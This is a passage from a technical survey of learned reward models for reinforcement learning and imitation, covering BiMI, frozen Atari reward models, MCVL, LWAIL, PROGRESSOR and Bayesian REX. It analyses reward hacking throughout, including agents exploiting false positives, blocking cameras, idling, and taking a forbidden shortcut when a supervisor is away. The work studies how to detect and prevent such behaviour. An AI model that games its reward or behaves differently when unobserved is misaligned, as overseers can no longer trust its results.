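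The feedback loop is plausible, but the proof has a gap. The proof that B₂ cannot be positive requires a "pessimistic" heuristic, meaning that in every state the immediate reward plus γ times the best next value of h is at least h. The paper equates this with h never exceeding V*, but the two conditions differ. In a corridor with a far state, a near state and then the goal, the true values are 0.9 and 1 when γ = 0.9. A heuristic equal to those values meets the condition, but a single false negative that sets h to 0 in the near state breaks it. From the far state, moving on then gives 0.9 × 0 = 0 and waiting gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, both less than the far state's h of 0.9, even though h never exceeds V*.

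The difference can change what the agent does. In this framework, each move earns its ordinary reward plus (1 − β)γ times h in the next state, and the discount factor becomes βγ. With β = 0.5, going to the goal from the far state is worth 0.45, while waiting there forever is worth about 0.74, so the missed reward also creates a trap. A cap on the reward for each instruction would limit this trap, but it would limit repeated false positives in the same way.

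The claim that the bias can grow without limit is also too strong, because discounting and a finite reward keep B₂ finite. A higher upper bound allows slower learning but doesn't prove that it occurs. The appendix to the 2024 paper retains an earlier attempt at a proof, a convergence analysis that ends in the same formula as the 2023 paper's theorem, but marks it as deprecated because a reviewer had found it problematic.

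The theory also assumes that every successful route passes through the states or actions named in the instructions. But in the researchers' own experiment, agents trained with RND alone found a shortcut in Montezuma's Revenge by jumping straight to a rope, skipping the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions. That may explain why they learned faster than agents with only the perfect instruction reward.

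### BiMI: fewer and smaller rewards

The first part of the proposed remedy, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), replaces the continuous similarity score with a yes-or-no signal. It uses the scores of pairs known to be correct to set a threshold q̂ that about 90% of them should pass. A trajectory that reaches q̂ earns the reward once, and the program moves on to the next instruction, so an agent can no longer accumulate reward by staying at a moderate similarity.

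The second part reduces the reward for instructions that trigger too often. Let p(l) be an instruction's share of all the matches detected in the previous policy's rollouts. The full reward is

r = max(1[score ≥ q̂] − p(l), 0),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose one instruction accounts for 80% of all matches and two others for 10% each. A match with the first then earns 0.2, and a match with either of the others earns 0.9. The subtraction is a simplified form of mutual information, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about which instruction it fulfils. A match that occurs all the time reveals little.

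Frequency is an imperfect sign of error, though. If an agent has learned to complete only the first instruction, and no other instruction ever triggers, then p(l) = 1 and the correct behaviour earns no reward.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Pixl2R, threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
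| Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, threshold only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues report average improvements of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-, but these averages come mostly from Minigrid. Without DEIR, neither version of BiMI matched DEIR alone in any game. Combining BiMI with DEIR worked best in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0.267 or 0.279, compared with 0.174 for DEIR alone. The rewards in that game also became concentrated in important places, and agents earned very little for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid the combination was only slightly ahead of DEIR, and in Crafter it remained well behind even plain PPO.

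Some of the missed rewards are deliberate, since the threshold is meant to reject about a tenth of correct trajectories. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gain from BiMI alone in Montezuma's Revenge was modest because it rarely gives a reward. In Crafter, an agent has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and the frequency term reduced the reward for such repeated actions. Adding that term to the threshold lowered Pixl2R's score from 10.7 to 7.95.

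Anyone reimplementing the threshold should check its direction. Read literally, the published pseudo-code with the stated setting of 0.9 puts the threshold at the 90th percentile of the correct pairs' scores, which would reject nine in ten of them. The threshold used in the experiments must have accepted nearly all correct pairs, because the reported recall for the CLIP-based models is 0.95 to 0.98.

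A threshold that accepts most correct pairs can also accept many incorrect ones if the encoder does not separate their scores well. When Huang and colleagues used X-CLIP, an encoder pretrained on video, in Minigrid, the threshold accepted 97% of the correct pairs, but only 17% of the pairs it accepted were correct. BiMI would reward a false match only once, but it would also move the agent on to the next instruction with the current one unfinished.

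## Frozen reward models: an Atari failure and later tests

XIRL, RoboCLIP and ORCA kept their encoders and references frozen while the policy trained, so the reward was a fixed function of the agent's behaviour. BootIfOL froze its encoder only partway through training, and PROGRESSOR, a method that estimates progress from video, kept retraining its reward on the policy's rollouts.

### What freezing prevents and what it leaves open

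Many learning algorithms estimate how much reward each action will bring, and these estimates go out of date when the reward changes. For example, retraining the encoder could double every distance in latent space. The states would keep the same ranking by closeness to the expert, but the agent's estimates would be wrong by a factor of two. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, called deep reinforcement learning very sensitive to the scale of the reward, and they rescaled their learned reward every 100,000 steps.

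A frozen reward's scale stays fixed, and it can't learn anything false from the policy's rollouts, as BootIfOL's encoder may have done. But its errors are never corrected, and training can lead the policy to exploit them at any point.

Suppose a game has 1,000 states, and the learned reward is correct in all but one, where it is too high by 1. On states drawn at random, the average error is only 0.001. But if an episode lasts 100 steps and doing the task properly earns 50, a policy that reaches the faulty state quickly and stays there earns nearly twice as much.

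The largest error therefore matters more than the average. If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε in every state the policy can reach, the policy that maximizes it over T steps falls at most 2Tε short of the best possible true return. This is because the learned reward may overstate that policy's return by up to Tε and understate the best policy's return by as much. In the example ε is 1, so the guarantee is useless.

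In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued against freezing the reward model because, without further feedback, nobody can correct the loopholes an agent discovers. Training the reward model alongside the agent also reduces distribution shift. They noted that an agent can fool the reward model only by producing misleading observations through its actions, whereas a researcher trying to fool an image classifier can edit the image directly.

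### The 2018 Atari experiment

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Their reward came from preferences and demonstrations, not from an embedding distance. A network read the screen and output a reward directly. To train it, an annotator compared pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one. In most experiments the annotator was a program that consulted the real score. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, the model's probability that the annotator prefers the first is

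P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

Demonstrations gave the policy a starting point, and in some runs they also supplied extra comparisons in which the demonstrated clip counted as better.

Normally, training alternated between the policy and the reward model. The policy trained for 100,000 steps on a fixed reward, the annotator labelled new clips of its behaviour, and the reward model then trained on all the labels so far. This cycle ran 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps and 6,800 labels.

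For the frozen test, the researchers took the fully trained reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than normally trained agents in any game, although a finished reward model should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the training curves show the predicted return rising dramatically while the game score collapses.

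These curves show a trained policy overoptimizing its reward during training, which the BootIfOL and RoboCLIP studies did not measure. Too little guidance can't explain the low scores, because the agents were very successful at raising the predicted return. The evidence is limited, though, because the curves show one run per game.

Ibarz and colleagues show the exploits in linked videos without describing them individually, but they give imprecisely timed rewards from the model as the general cause. The formula for P helps to explain this imprecision. P depends only on each clip's total reward, so a reward that arrives several steps early has no effect on P as long as it falls within the same clip. If the model rewarded an agent for approaching a key instead of picking it up, for example, the agent could collect the reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth beside the key.

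The normal procedure still allowed some exploitation. Scores sometimes fell for a while as the predicted return rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. However, the annotator could mark the new behaviour as bad once it appeared often enough in the clips. With the automatic annotator, the policy could exploit a loophole for 100,000 steps before the next round of labels, compared with 50 million steps under the frozen model.

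The frozen models had seemed accurate when the researchers compared predicted and true rewards for agents from their most successful runs. Predictions from the models trained on automatic labels generally matched the score well, especially over 1,000 steps. But those agents had trained alongside the models, so the comparison covered behaviour for which the models already had labels.

Leike and colleagues reprinted the Atari curves as an example of an agent exploiting a learned reward. They added no new experiment, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg worked on both papers.

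A policy could exploit errors in an embedding reward in the same way, but the curves might look different. A reward based on negative distance has a maximum of zero, which the expert already reaches, so the policy can't earn more than the expert. Its learned return would level off near the expert's even though the policy hadn't completed the task. RoboCLIP's reward is a scalar product, which doesn't have this limit.

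### Seven tasks with a built-in flaw

Freezing the reward model worked better in a more recent test. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built tasks in which the reward the agent observes is deliberately flawed. In Reacher, for example, a simulated arm is meant to move its tip to a target, but holding the tip in a small fixed region for 15 consecutive steps earns 50 extra points.

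The MCVL method screens new experience before the agent learns from it. When an observed reward differs from the predicted one, MCVL trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It keeps the experience only if the first copy scores at least as high as the second under the agent's current estimate of return.

To measure what the screening contributed, they ran a baseline without it. They fitted a reward model to the observed rewards in data without exploits, froze it, and continued training the policy on its predictions. For the four grid games, the data came from versions with the flaw removed. For the three robot tasks, it came from random actions, which rarely trigger the flaw. The table compares the average of ten runs with an "oracle", an agent trained on the true reward.

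| Task | Flaw in the observed reward | Result with the frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | a tile pays +5 to an agent that moves the box the wrong way | matched the oracle |
| Rocks and Diamonds | a switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 | matched the oracle |
| Reacher | holding the arm in one region pays +50 | matched the oracle |
| Ant | hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus | matched the oracle |
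| HalfCheetah | running with the front tip close to the ground pays a bonus | matched the oracle |
| Absent Supervisor | a forbidden shortcut costs nothing when the supervisor is away | far below the oracle |
| Tomato Watering | a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato | observed return rose, true performance fell |

Freezing the reward model protected the agent in Reacher, probably because the model had never been trained on the 50-point bonus and so had not learned to predict it. Opryshko and colleagues explain that a reward model that kept training without the screening would have learned the bonus.

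In Absent Supervisor, nine of the ten runs ended below the oracle's worst run. The supervisor was always present in the pretraining data, so the data did not determine the reward for taking the shortcut when the supervisor was away. A related experiment suggests that the network handled such changes badly. Its predicted rewards became far less accurate when the number of supervisors rose from one to ten, even though this changed only the game's appearance.

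The paper describes the collapse as reward hacking, but the evidence is incomplete. The observed return also stayed low, and the paper does not plot the frozen model's predicted return for this task. The policy may have found behavior that the model wrongly rewarded, or the model may have guided it poorly.

Tomato Watering shows a clearer pattern of hacking, but it does not allow a fair comparison with MCVL, whose screening used a simulation that the bucket could not affect. No encoder could prevent this kind of hacking alone, because a false observation lacks the information needed to detect the failure.

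Some runs failed even on tasks where the average result was successful. In one Ant run, the policy drove the predicted return far above any achievable true return while its true performance collapsed, as in the Atari games. Three of the ten Ant runs and three of the ten HalfCheetah runs ended below the oracle's worst run. With the screening, two Ant runs and one HalfCheetah run did.

Opryshko and colleagues conclude that freezing the reward model is enough when the pretraining data already capture the true reward. They expect the screening to matter more when the dataset is too small to capture it. Their reward model had an advantage over most encoders because it learned from numerical rewards that were correct in most of the pretraining data. An encoder trained on expert videos has no such rewards to learn from, so embedding rewards may do worse than five successes out of seven.

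### A frozen encoder with a discriminator that keeps training

An imitation reward has an encoder and a rule for comparing the agent with the expert, and a designer can freeze one without the other. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, froze the encoder φ and kept training a discriminator f. The method, LWAIL, works with simulator states instead of images. For two consecutive states s and s′, the discriminator is trained to maximize

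E_agent[f(φ(s), φ(s′))] − E_expert[f(φ(s), φ(s′))],

where each E is an average over the agent's or the expert's transitions. The output of f may change by no more than the distance between two inputs. With this restriction, the maximum equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the optimal-transport cost of matching the agent's transitions to the expert's. The agent's reward is −f, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1.

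The gripper example shows what the continued training adds. Suppose the frozen encoder keeps both the gripper's position x and the object's position y. For simplicity, let f be linear and compare single states. The expert's states average (0.5, 0.5), and an untrained agent stays near (0,0). The best f then gives a reward of (x + y)/√2, which is 1.41 at both the finished state (1,1) and the false positive (2,0). If f were frozen here, the agent could exploit it indefinitely.

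If the agent moves to the false positive at (2,0) and stays there, the reward after the next update is about −0.95x + 0.32y. This gives −1.90 at (2,0) and −0.63 at the finished state, (1,1). But the starting state now earns 0, more than either, so the agent may move back and forth over several updates before it settles.

This correction is impossible if the encoder has discarded the difference. With the one-number encoder z = (x + y)/√2, a gripper that moves alone at twice the expert's speed produces the expert's z at every step. The two averages in the objective are then equal for every f, so further training can't separate them. Bayesian REX, which freezes its features and considers many possible reward weights for them, has the same limit.

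To learn what to keep, LWAIL's encoder trains on predictions of the future. The model estimates V(s, s₊, g), the discounted number of visits to a state s₊ by an agent that starts in s and tries to reach a goal g. It has the form

V(s, s₊, g) = φ(s)ᵀ T(g) ψ(s₊),

where T and ψ are also learned. Two states with the same φ(s) therefore have the same predicted future for every goal. This can help in tasks such as the U-shaped maze, where straight-line distance is misleading. What the encoder learns still depends on its data. If the gripper never touched the object in the pretraining data, the encoder would have no examples of how pushing changes the object's position.

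Yang and colleagues trained the encoder on 10,000 pairs of consecutive states from random behaviour, about 1% as much data as the agent later collected. They then froze it and updated the discriminator every 4,000 steps. The expert data was a single trajectory of 1,000 steps. The table compares their encoder with three alternatives on four simulated walking and running tasks, where a score of 100 is roughly expert performance. CURL and PW-DICE are contrastive methods.

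| Embedding | Encoder training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWAIL | before the policy | 108.84 | 90.40 | 106.51 | 90.53 | 99.07 |
| PW-DICE | before the policy | 110.60 | 46.07 | 106.63 | 85.36 | 87.16 |
| CURL | alongside the policy | 105.70 | 87.62 | 102.97 | 52.03 | 87.08 |
| None | none | 108.34 | 85.98 | 62.39 | 40.72 | 74.36 |

The embedding made a larger difference in some other tasks. In a medium-sized maze with slightly varied starting positions, LWAIL scored 143.42 with the embedding and −17.00 without it. In a task where the policy swings a ball into a cup, it scored 84.85 with the embedding and 14.80 without it. More pretraining data did not help. The average on the walking and running tasks was 95.77 with a million random pairs and 97.23 with pretraining data from an expert.

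None of these comparisons isolates the effect of freezing. CURL and PW-DICE have almost the same average although only CURL kept training its encoder, but the two methods also differ in how positive pairs are selected, and each did much better than the other on one task. Updating the discriminator every 1,000 steps gave an average of 96.52, little different from the 95.00 with updates every 8,000 steps. Yang and colleagues did not test a discriminator that stopped training, or their own encoder with continued training.

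They plotted the learned reward beside the true reward for one training run per task. The two generally rose together with the embedding, but without it the learned reward was less stable and dropped suddenly in Walker2D and Ant. The Atari pattern does not appear in these plots, although a single run could easily miss a failure like the one in Ant under Opryshko and colleagues' frozen model.

### When freezing is enough

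The Atari and MCVL results differ partly because the new data differed in accuracy. In most of the Atari experiments, new labels reflected the real score, so freezing the reward model shut out accurate corrections. The rewards newly observed in the MCVL tasks contained the flaw, and freezing kept those errors out. An embedding reward usually receives neither new labels nor observed rewards, only unlabelled rollouts, and updating on them helps only if the rule for labelling them is right.

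Together with LWAIL, these results suggest when freezing is safe. A wholly frozen reward is safe if its training data already determine the correct reward in every state that the policy can reach and might come to prefer. If only the encoder is frozen and the discriminator keeps training, the encoder only has to represent successful and unsuccessful behaviour differently, because the discriminator can still learn which of them resembles the expert's. LWAIL's results are consistent with this second condition but do not test it directly.

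The condition is hard to verify from recorded behaviour alone. Ibarz and colleagues used a more demanding check, in which they trained a new policy on the frozen reward and measured its task success separately.

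## PROGRESSOR: retraining the reward on the policy's own behaviour

Ibarz and colleagues could correct their reward model during training because an annotator kept judging the policy's new clips. A designer who has only expert videos gets no such judgments. In *PROGRESSOR* (2025), Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues instead retrained the reward model on the policy's rollouts by assuming that each rollout had made slightly less progress than the model currently estimated. This lowers the scores of false positives, but it can also lower those of successful rollouts.

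### Estimating progress between two images

PROGRESSOR's reward is an estimate of progress, not a distance between embeddings. An encoder embeds a starting image, the current image and a goal image. Further layers combine the three embeddings and output a normal distribution over progress, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Progress is 0 at the starting image and 1 at the goal image.

The initial training uses only expert videos. The program picks three frames from one video, numbered i, j and g in order of time, and labels the middle one with

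δ = (j − i)/(g − i).

For frames 10, 40 and 110, the label δ is 30/100 = 0.3. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a narrow normal distribution centred on δ and the network's output. The label is accurate only if the expert makes steady progress, which Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge may not happen in every task.

The reward subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the estimated progress:

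r = μ − αH, with H = ln σ + 1.42.

H is the entropy of the normal distribution, which grows with σ, and α is 0.4 in all the experiments.

### What the entropy penalty can detect

Since the first round of training uses only expert frames, σ mainly reflects how much the labels of similar-looking frames differ. If a robot arm hovers over the same spot at 20% and 80% of a task, and the two images look the same, the best prediction is a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the penalty lowers the reward there. The penalty is sensible for an ambiguous image, but it applies equally to an agent that is doing the task correctly.

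The expert data don't determine σ for states the expert never visited, so the network may predict a small σ there. In the gripper example, a network that relies on x + y gives the false positive at (2,0) the same mean and σ as the finished state at (1,1), so both receive the same penalty.

The penalty can also distort the reward. H becomes negative once σ falls below about 0.24, and the penalty then adds to the reward. With α = 0.4, a twelvefold drop in σ raises the reward by about as much as completing the whole task. For example, the reward is 1.27 for an untouched object with μ = 0 and σ = 0.01, but only 1.19 for a finished task with μ = 1 and σ = 0.15. Ayalew and colleagues did not report values of σ, so it is unknown whether σ varies this much in practice. They also published no ablation of the penalty, so their results do not show whether it prevented any exploitation.

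### Push-back, step by step

Ayalew and colleagues call their retraining rule push-back. It works as follows.

1. Pretrain the reward model on expert videos, for 10,000 steps in the simulated experiments.
2. Run the policy and store its rollouts.
3. At regular intervals, train the reward model on expert frames with their usual labels.
4. Take three frames from a recent rollout and compute the model's current estimate μ. Train the model toward a normal distribution with mean βμ and standard deviation 1/(g − i), where β = 0.9.
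5. Train the policy on the updated reward, and return to step 2.

Suppose the model first scores a false positive at 0.9. If every update reached its target exactly, the score would fall to 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 over the first three updates, and to 0.31 after ten. In practice, each update moves the estimate only part of the way to its target. The reduction is proportional to the estimate, so push-back most strongly affects states that look nearly finished and has little effect on states near the start.

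The expert frames in step 3 counteract this decline wherever the model cannot distinguish a rollout from the expert. Let w be the weight of the expert frames in training and v the weight of the rollout frames that look the same. If both kinds of frame have the same σ, the estimate m settles where the two pulls balance:

w(δ − m) = v(1 − β)m, so m = wδ/(w + 0.1v).

With equal weights, the predicted progress for a finished state settles at 1/1.1 = 0.91. For a state that resembles no expert frame, w = 0 and the predicted progress falls toward zero.

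This also shows when push-back fails to remove a false positive. As long as the network relies on x + y, it gives the states (2,0) and (1,1) the same estimate, and training on the expert frames keeps that estimate at about 0.91. However, push-back also updates the encoder. If the encoder represented the object's position separately, the network could give the two states different estimates and reduce its loss.

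Push-back and the entropy penalty can work against each other. The target in step 4 has a very small standard deviation, only 0.01 for frames 100 steps apart, so the model learns to predict a small σ for states that the policy visits often. If σ at a false positive fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the entropy term would raise the reward by 0.64. Starting from 0.9, μ would need about 12 updates that each match the target exactly to cancel that increase. The published push-back formula omits the minimum standard deviation used for expert targets, so rollouts could even end up with a larger confidence bonus than expert trajectories. Ayalew and colleagues did not test this interaction.

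### Six tasks, with and without push-back

The simulated experiments used six Meta-world tasks: opening a door, opening a drawer, hammering, inserting a peg from the side, picking and placing a puck, and reaching a target. Each task had 100 expert trajectories. The policies trained for 1.5 million steps on the learned reward alone, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

The PROGRESSOR paper compares its method with five baselines. TCN is the time-contrastive method of Sermanet and colleagues. GAIL takes its reward from a discriminator, as GAIfO does. ROT uses optimal transport, and SOIL infers the expert's missing actions. Rank2Reward learns to order video frames and adds a classifier that separates expert data from rollouts.

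PROGRESSOR did better than the baselines on most tasks. In drawer opening and hammering, it needed a tenth of the training steps to overtake them. It performed well at door opening and peg insertion, where almost all the other methods failed entirely. The paper gives these results as curves, without a table of final values.

Removing push-back hurt performance most in door opening and hammering. Ayalew and colleagues say this is because these tasks require finer discrimination between expert behaviour and rollouts. As with BootIfOL's ablations, the curves show the true return but not the learned reward, so they do not establish that the policies exploited false positives.

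Without push-back, PROGRESSOR still beat every baseline in drawer opening and reaching. This weakens Ayalew and colleagues' explanation for why TCN failed all six tasks. They attribute the failure to TCN's lack of online updates, but PROGRESSOR succeeded at some tasks without learning from rollouts, so the kind of reward must matter as well.

The supplement to *PROGRESSOR* (2025) compares several values of β on the hammering task, using a single seed, and 0.9 gave the highest return. The supplement also describes β = 0 as the version without push-back, but under the formula, β = 0 would train every rollout estimate toward zero, while β = 1 would leave the mean unchanged.

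Push-back seems to have hurt performance on the reaching task, which was the easiest to finish early. The policy's return peaked after about 10% of the training steps and then declined. It declined less without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back penalized the agent too heavily once its behaviour closely resembled the expert's.

The balance formula shows one way this could happen. An agent that reaches the target early spends the rest of the episode there, so its rollouts contain many frames of the finished state. If these frames have ten times the weight of the matching expert frames, the estimate for the finished state settles at 1/(1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.5. The estimate for a state 60% of the way to the target, with equal weights, settles at 0.6/1.1 = 0.55. If σ is the same in both states, the agent earns more by stopping short of the target. The paper does not plot the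 estimates during training, so it is unclear whether this caused the decline.

The real-robot experiments did not use push-back. Ayalew and colleagues trained the reward model on first-person kitchen videos, froze it, and used its estimates to weight recorded demonstrations, half of which had failed. The resulting policies outperformed those trained with three other reward models on average over four tasks. This shows that the estimates can help separate recorded successes from failures, but the experiments did not let a policy search for states that the frozen model overrated.

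### When successful rollouts count as failures

This problem is worse in GAIL, because its discriminator treats every rollout as a negative, as BootIfOL's encoder did. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that as the agent improves, the discriminator relies more and more on irrelevant features, such as the colour of the gripper or an object's initial position.

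An experiment demonstrated this with a simulated arm that had to lift a red block. Adding two irrelevant blocks ruined GAIL's performance. The discriminator had memorized the initial block positions in all 100 human demonstrations, so it could recognize the expert perfectly regardless of whether the agent lifted anything.

Two checks support this diagnosis. When the agent's episodes started from block positions taken from the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the agent, and performance improved greatly. The researchers also collected 25 new human demonstrations. The discriminator scored the original demonstrations near 1 but labelled the new ones as the agent's, so it had learned to recognize particular recordings rather than successful lifting.

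TRAIL adds a constraint to the discriminator's training. The researchers collect the first ten frames of expert and agent episodes. Little or no task behaviour has occurred by then, so any difference between the two sets is probably irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator's accuracy on these frames is at least 50%, training reverses the loss for them, which makes the discriminator unlearn the difference.

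TRAIL also ends an agent's episode early if the discriminator's score stays above the episode's median for ten consecutive steps. Successful behaviour then rarely enters the agent's data, so training does less to make the discriminator separate successful rollouts from expert ones.

| Task | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the block | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift the block, two extra blocks present | about 30 | about 180 |

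Each score is the best average return during the first 12 hours of training, out of a possible 200. Early stopping was enough for the simple task, but the task with extra blocks also required the constraint. A discriminator built on fixed random features also did fairly well with the extra blocks, probably because such features made the positions harder to memorize, but it did clearly worse than TRAIL.

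PROGRESSOR could learn a similar shortcut, because it takes the starting image as an input, object positions vary between episodes, and it trains on 100 expert trajectories per task. If it memorized the experts' starting images, it could keep its progress estimates high for the experts while lowering them for every rollout, including successful ones. The constraint on early frames would not transfer directly, because progress in those frames is close to zero for both experts and agents. A better test would be to score new expert videos after push-back. Ayalew and colleagues recorded ten test trajectories per task that could be used for this, but they do not report how the estimates for those trajectories changed.

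### Treating rollouts as unlabelled

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) instead treated rollouts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, with expert demonstrations as the known successes. They trained the discriminator to separate success from failure.

Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. Write R₁(X) for the average loss from labelling the data X as success, and R₀(X) for the average loss from labelling it as failure. With labelled failures N and expert data P, the ordinary loss would be

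ηR₁(P) + (1 − η)R₀(N).

The failures are unknown, but the rollouts U consist of a share η of successes and a share 1 − η of failures. If the successes resemble the expert data, then R₀(U) = ηR₀(P) + (1 − η)R₀(N). Solving for the last term gives a loss that needs no labelled failures:

L = ηR₁(P) + max(−b, R₀(U) − ηR₀(P)).

The subtraction removes the penalty that successful rollouts would add. The average loss on real failures cannot be negative, but a large network can make the estimated difference negative by memorizing the expert data. The maximum, with a small allowance b, removes the benefit of this memorization.

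For example, suppose half the rollouts succeed and end in a state that looks exactly like the expert's final state. That state has weight 1 in the expert data and 0.5 in the agent data, so the best score an ordinary discriminator can give it is 1/1.5 = 0.67. With η = 0.5, the subtraction cancels the agent's weight, and the score can rise to 1. The failed rollouts still score 0.

The result depends on η, which is unknown in advance and should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed. If every rollout in the example succeeded but η stayed at 0.5, the score for success would drop to 0.5, the same as with an ordinary discriminator. If η is too high, the formula subtracts too much and failures can be scored as successes. In their lifting task, 0.5 worked best, while low values made the discriminator reject everything and high values made it accept everything.

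The experiments covered a walking task and two tasks for a simulated arm, lifting and stacking, with five training runs each. All the imitation methods did well at walking. In lifting, the new loss reached nearly expert performance and learned faster than GAIL. In stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps, while the new method went on to reach a much better result, though still below the expert's. During training on lifting, GAIL's discriminator classified more and more new expert demonstrations as failures. The new discriminator still classified all of them as successes, and it classified more rollouts as successes as the policy improved.

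Xu and Denil also used the discriminator to guard a separate reward model, trained on states with known rewards. The agent receives the predicted reward only if the discriminator judges the state similar enough to that training data. Without this check, trained policies found clear false positives. A walking agent held a walking pose without moving. A lifting agent dropped the object, but the predicted reward stayed high because the gripper was outside the camera's view. A stacking agent blocked the camera's view of all the objects. This is direct evidence of reward hacking because they show the predicted rewards beside the behaviour.

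The guarded reward fell when the walking agent stopped moving and when the gripper left the view. In the lifting task, policies trained with it performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward. In the walking task, taking the lowest prediction from an ensemble helped at first, but performance later got worse because none of the models was reliable in the new states.

PROGRESSOR's β has the same problem as η. Ayalew and colleagues suggest varying it during training. Moving β toward 1 as the policy succeeds more often would reduce the penalty on good rollouts, but choosing the right value would require estimating how many rollouts succeed.

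### Newer rewards based on progress

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) adapts push-back for an agent that learns several tasks in sequence. It trains the estimates for rollouts toward a fixed, wide distribution centred on zero, instead of toward 0.9 times the current estimate. The wide target keeps the model from becoming falsely confident about rollouts, but it still treats successful rollouts as having made no progress. In an ablation on a window-closing task, removing push-back substantially lowered the success rate. Tan and colleagues attribute this to false positives in unexplored states, though they do not report the learned rewards of the failing policies. They plot the estimates for one failed trajectory, which stay low, but this is weak evidence because the text describes parts of the result as what one would expect to see.

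ProgAgent also rewards changes in progress instead of its level. For estimated progress Φ and discount factor γ, the reward is γΦ(oₜ) − Φ(oₜ₋₁). Tan and colleagues say that this form leaves the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee applies when the designer adds this term to a true task reward. When the term is the only reward, the discounted rewards over an episode of T steps add up to γᵀΦ(o_T) − Φ(o₀). The return therefore depends on how complete the task looks in the last image, and a false positive there yields the same return as a real success.

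*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen model instead of retraining on rollouts. The model compares the agent's last five frames with clips from one successful demonstration and takes the position of the best match as the agent's progress. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the match passes a confidence threshold and the progress exceeds its previous maximum, and 0 otherwise. The threshold comes from comparisons within the demonstration, so the method needs no examples of failure.

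This limits the reward an agent can get from a false positive. An agent that stays in one collects a single reward, whereas PROGRESSOR's reward continues at every step. An agent that jumps straight to a match near the end also misses the rewards for all the stages in between. But a state that closely resembles the demonstration can still pass the threshold when the task hasn't been done.

Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth. The failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one with the confidence threshold, and about 1.89 times as much without it. In a separate ablation, removing the threshold also lowered success in both tasks. A threshold that was too strict also did harm, because it rejected real progress.

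RARM had the best overall success rates on nine simulated tasks, in a comparison that included RoboCLIP and TemporalOT. Unlike PROGRESSOR's agents, all the agents in that comparison also received a signal when they completed the task. That signal gives a policy an incentive to move on from a false positive.

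## Bayesian REX: a do-nothing policy exposed by uncertainty

PROGRESSOR's entropy penalty depends on one network's uncertainty, and a network trained only on expert frames may be overconfident about states the expert never visited. An alternative is to collect many rewards that all fit the demonstrations and check whether they score a new policy similarly. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman et al., 2020) does this for Atari games with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX).

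### Many rewards on one frozen encoder

The encoder turns four consecutive game frames into 64 numbers. Brown and colleagues trained it on 12 recordings of mediocre play, with the score hidden, using five losses. A variational autoencoder loss penalizes errors in reconstructing the frames. Two dynamics losses penalize errors in predicting which action the player took between two frames and what follows an action. A temporal-distance loss does the same for predicting how many steps separate two frames, and a ranking loss for predicting which of two recordings earned the higher game score.

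They then froze the encoder φ and defined the reward as

R(s) = w · φ(s),

where w is a list of 64 weights. This is a weighted sum of features, not a distance to the expert, so an agent can earn more than any demonstration did. It also means that an agent can keep adding reward by staying alive.

The 12 recordings form 66 ranked pairs. Each weighting w gives every ranking a probability, calculated from predicted returns with the formula that Ibarz and colleagues used. A recording's predicted return is w · Φ, where Φ is the sum of its embeddings. Many different weightings fit all 66 rankings well, so Brown and colleagues drew 200,000 of them instead of choosing one. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each weighting in proportion to its probability given the rankings. Each step takes little computation because the embeddings never change, and a laptop needed about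 five minutes for 100,000 weightings.

Bayesian REX evaluates a policy by running it 100 times, averaging its summed embeddings and multiplying the result by each weighting to get a distribution of predicted returns. The 5th percentile serves as a lower bound, since 95% of the weightings predict a higher return.

### A policy that never acts

Brown and colleagues tested the method on four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training an agent on the true score. The better policies also survived longer. They suspected that a small positive reward at every step would make a long, useless episode look good, so they hand-wrote a policy that never takes an action. In the shooting game Beam Rider, this policy survives until the emulator stops the game.

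| Policy | Predicted mean return | 5th percentile | Game score | Steps | Predicted mean per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,372.6 | 0.012 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,412.8 | 0.016 |
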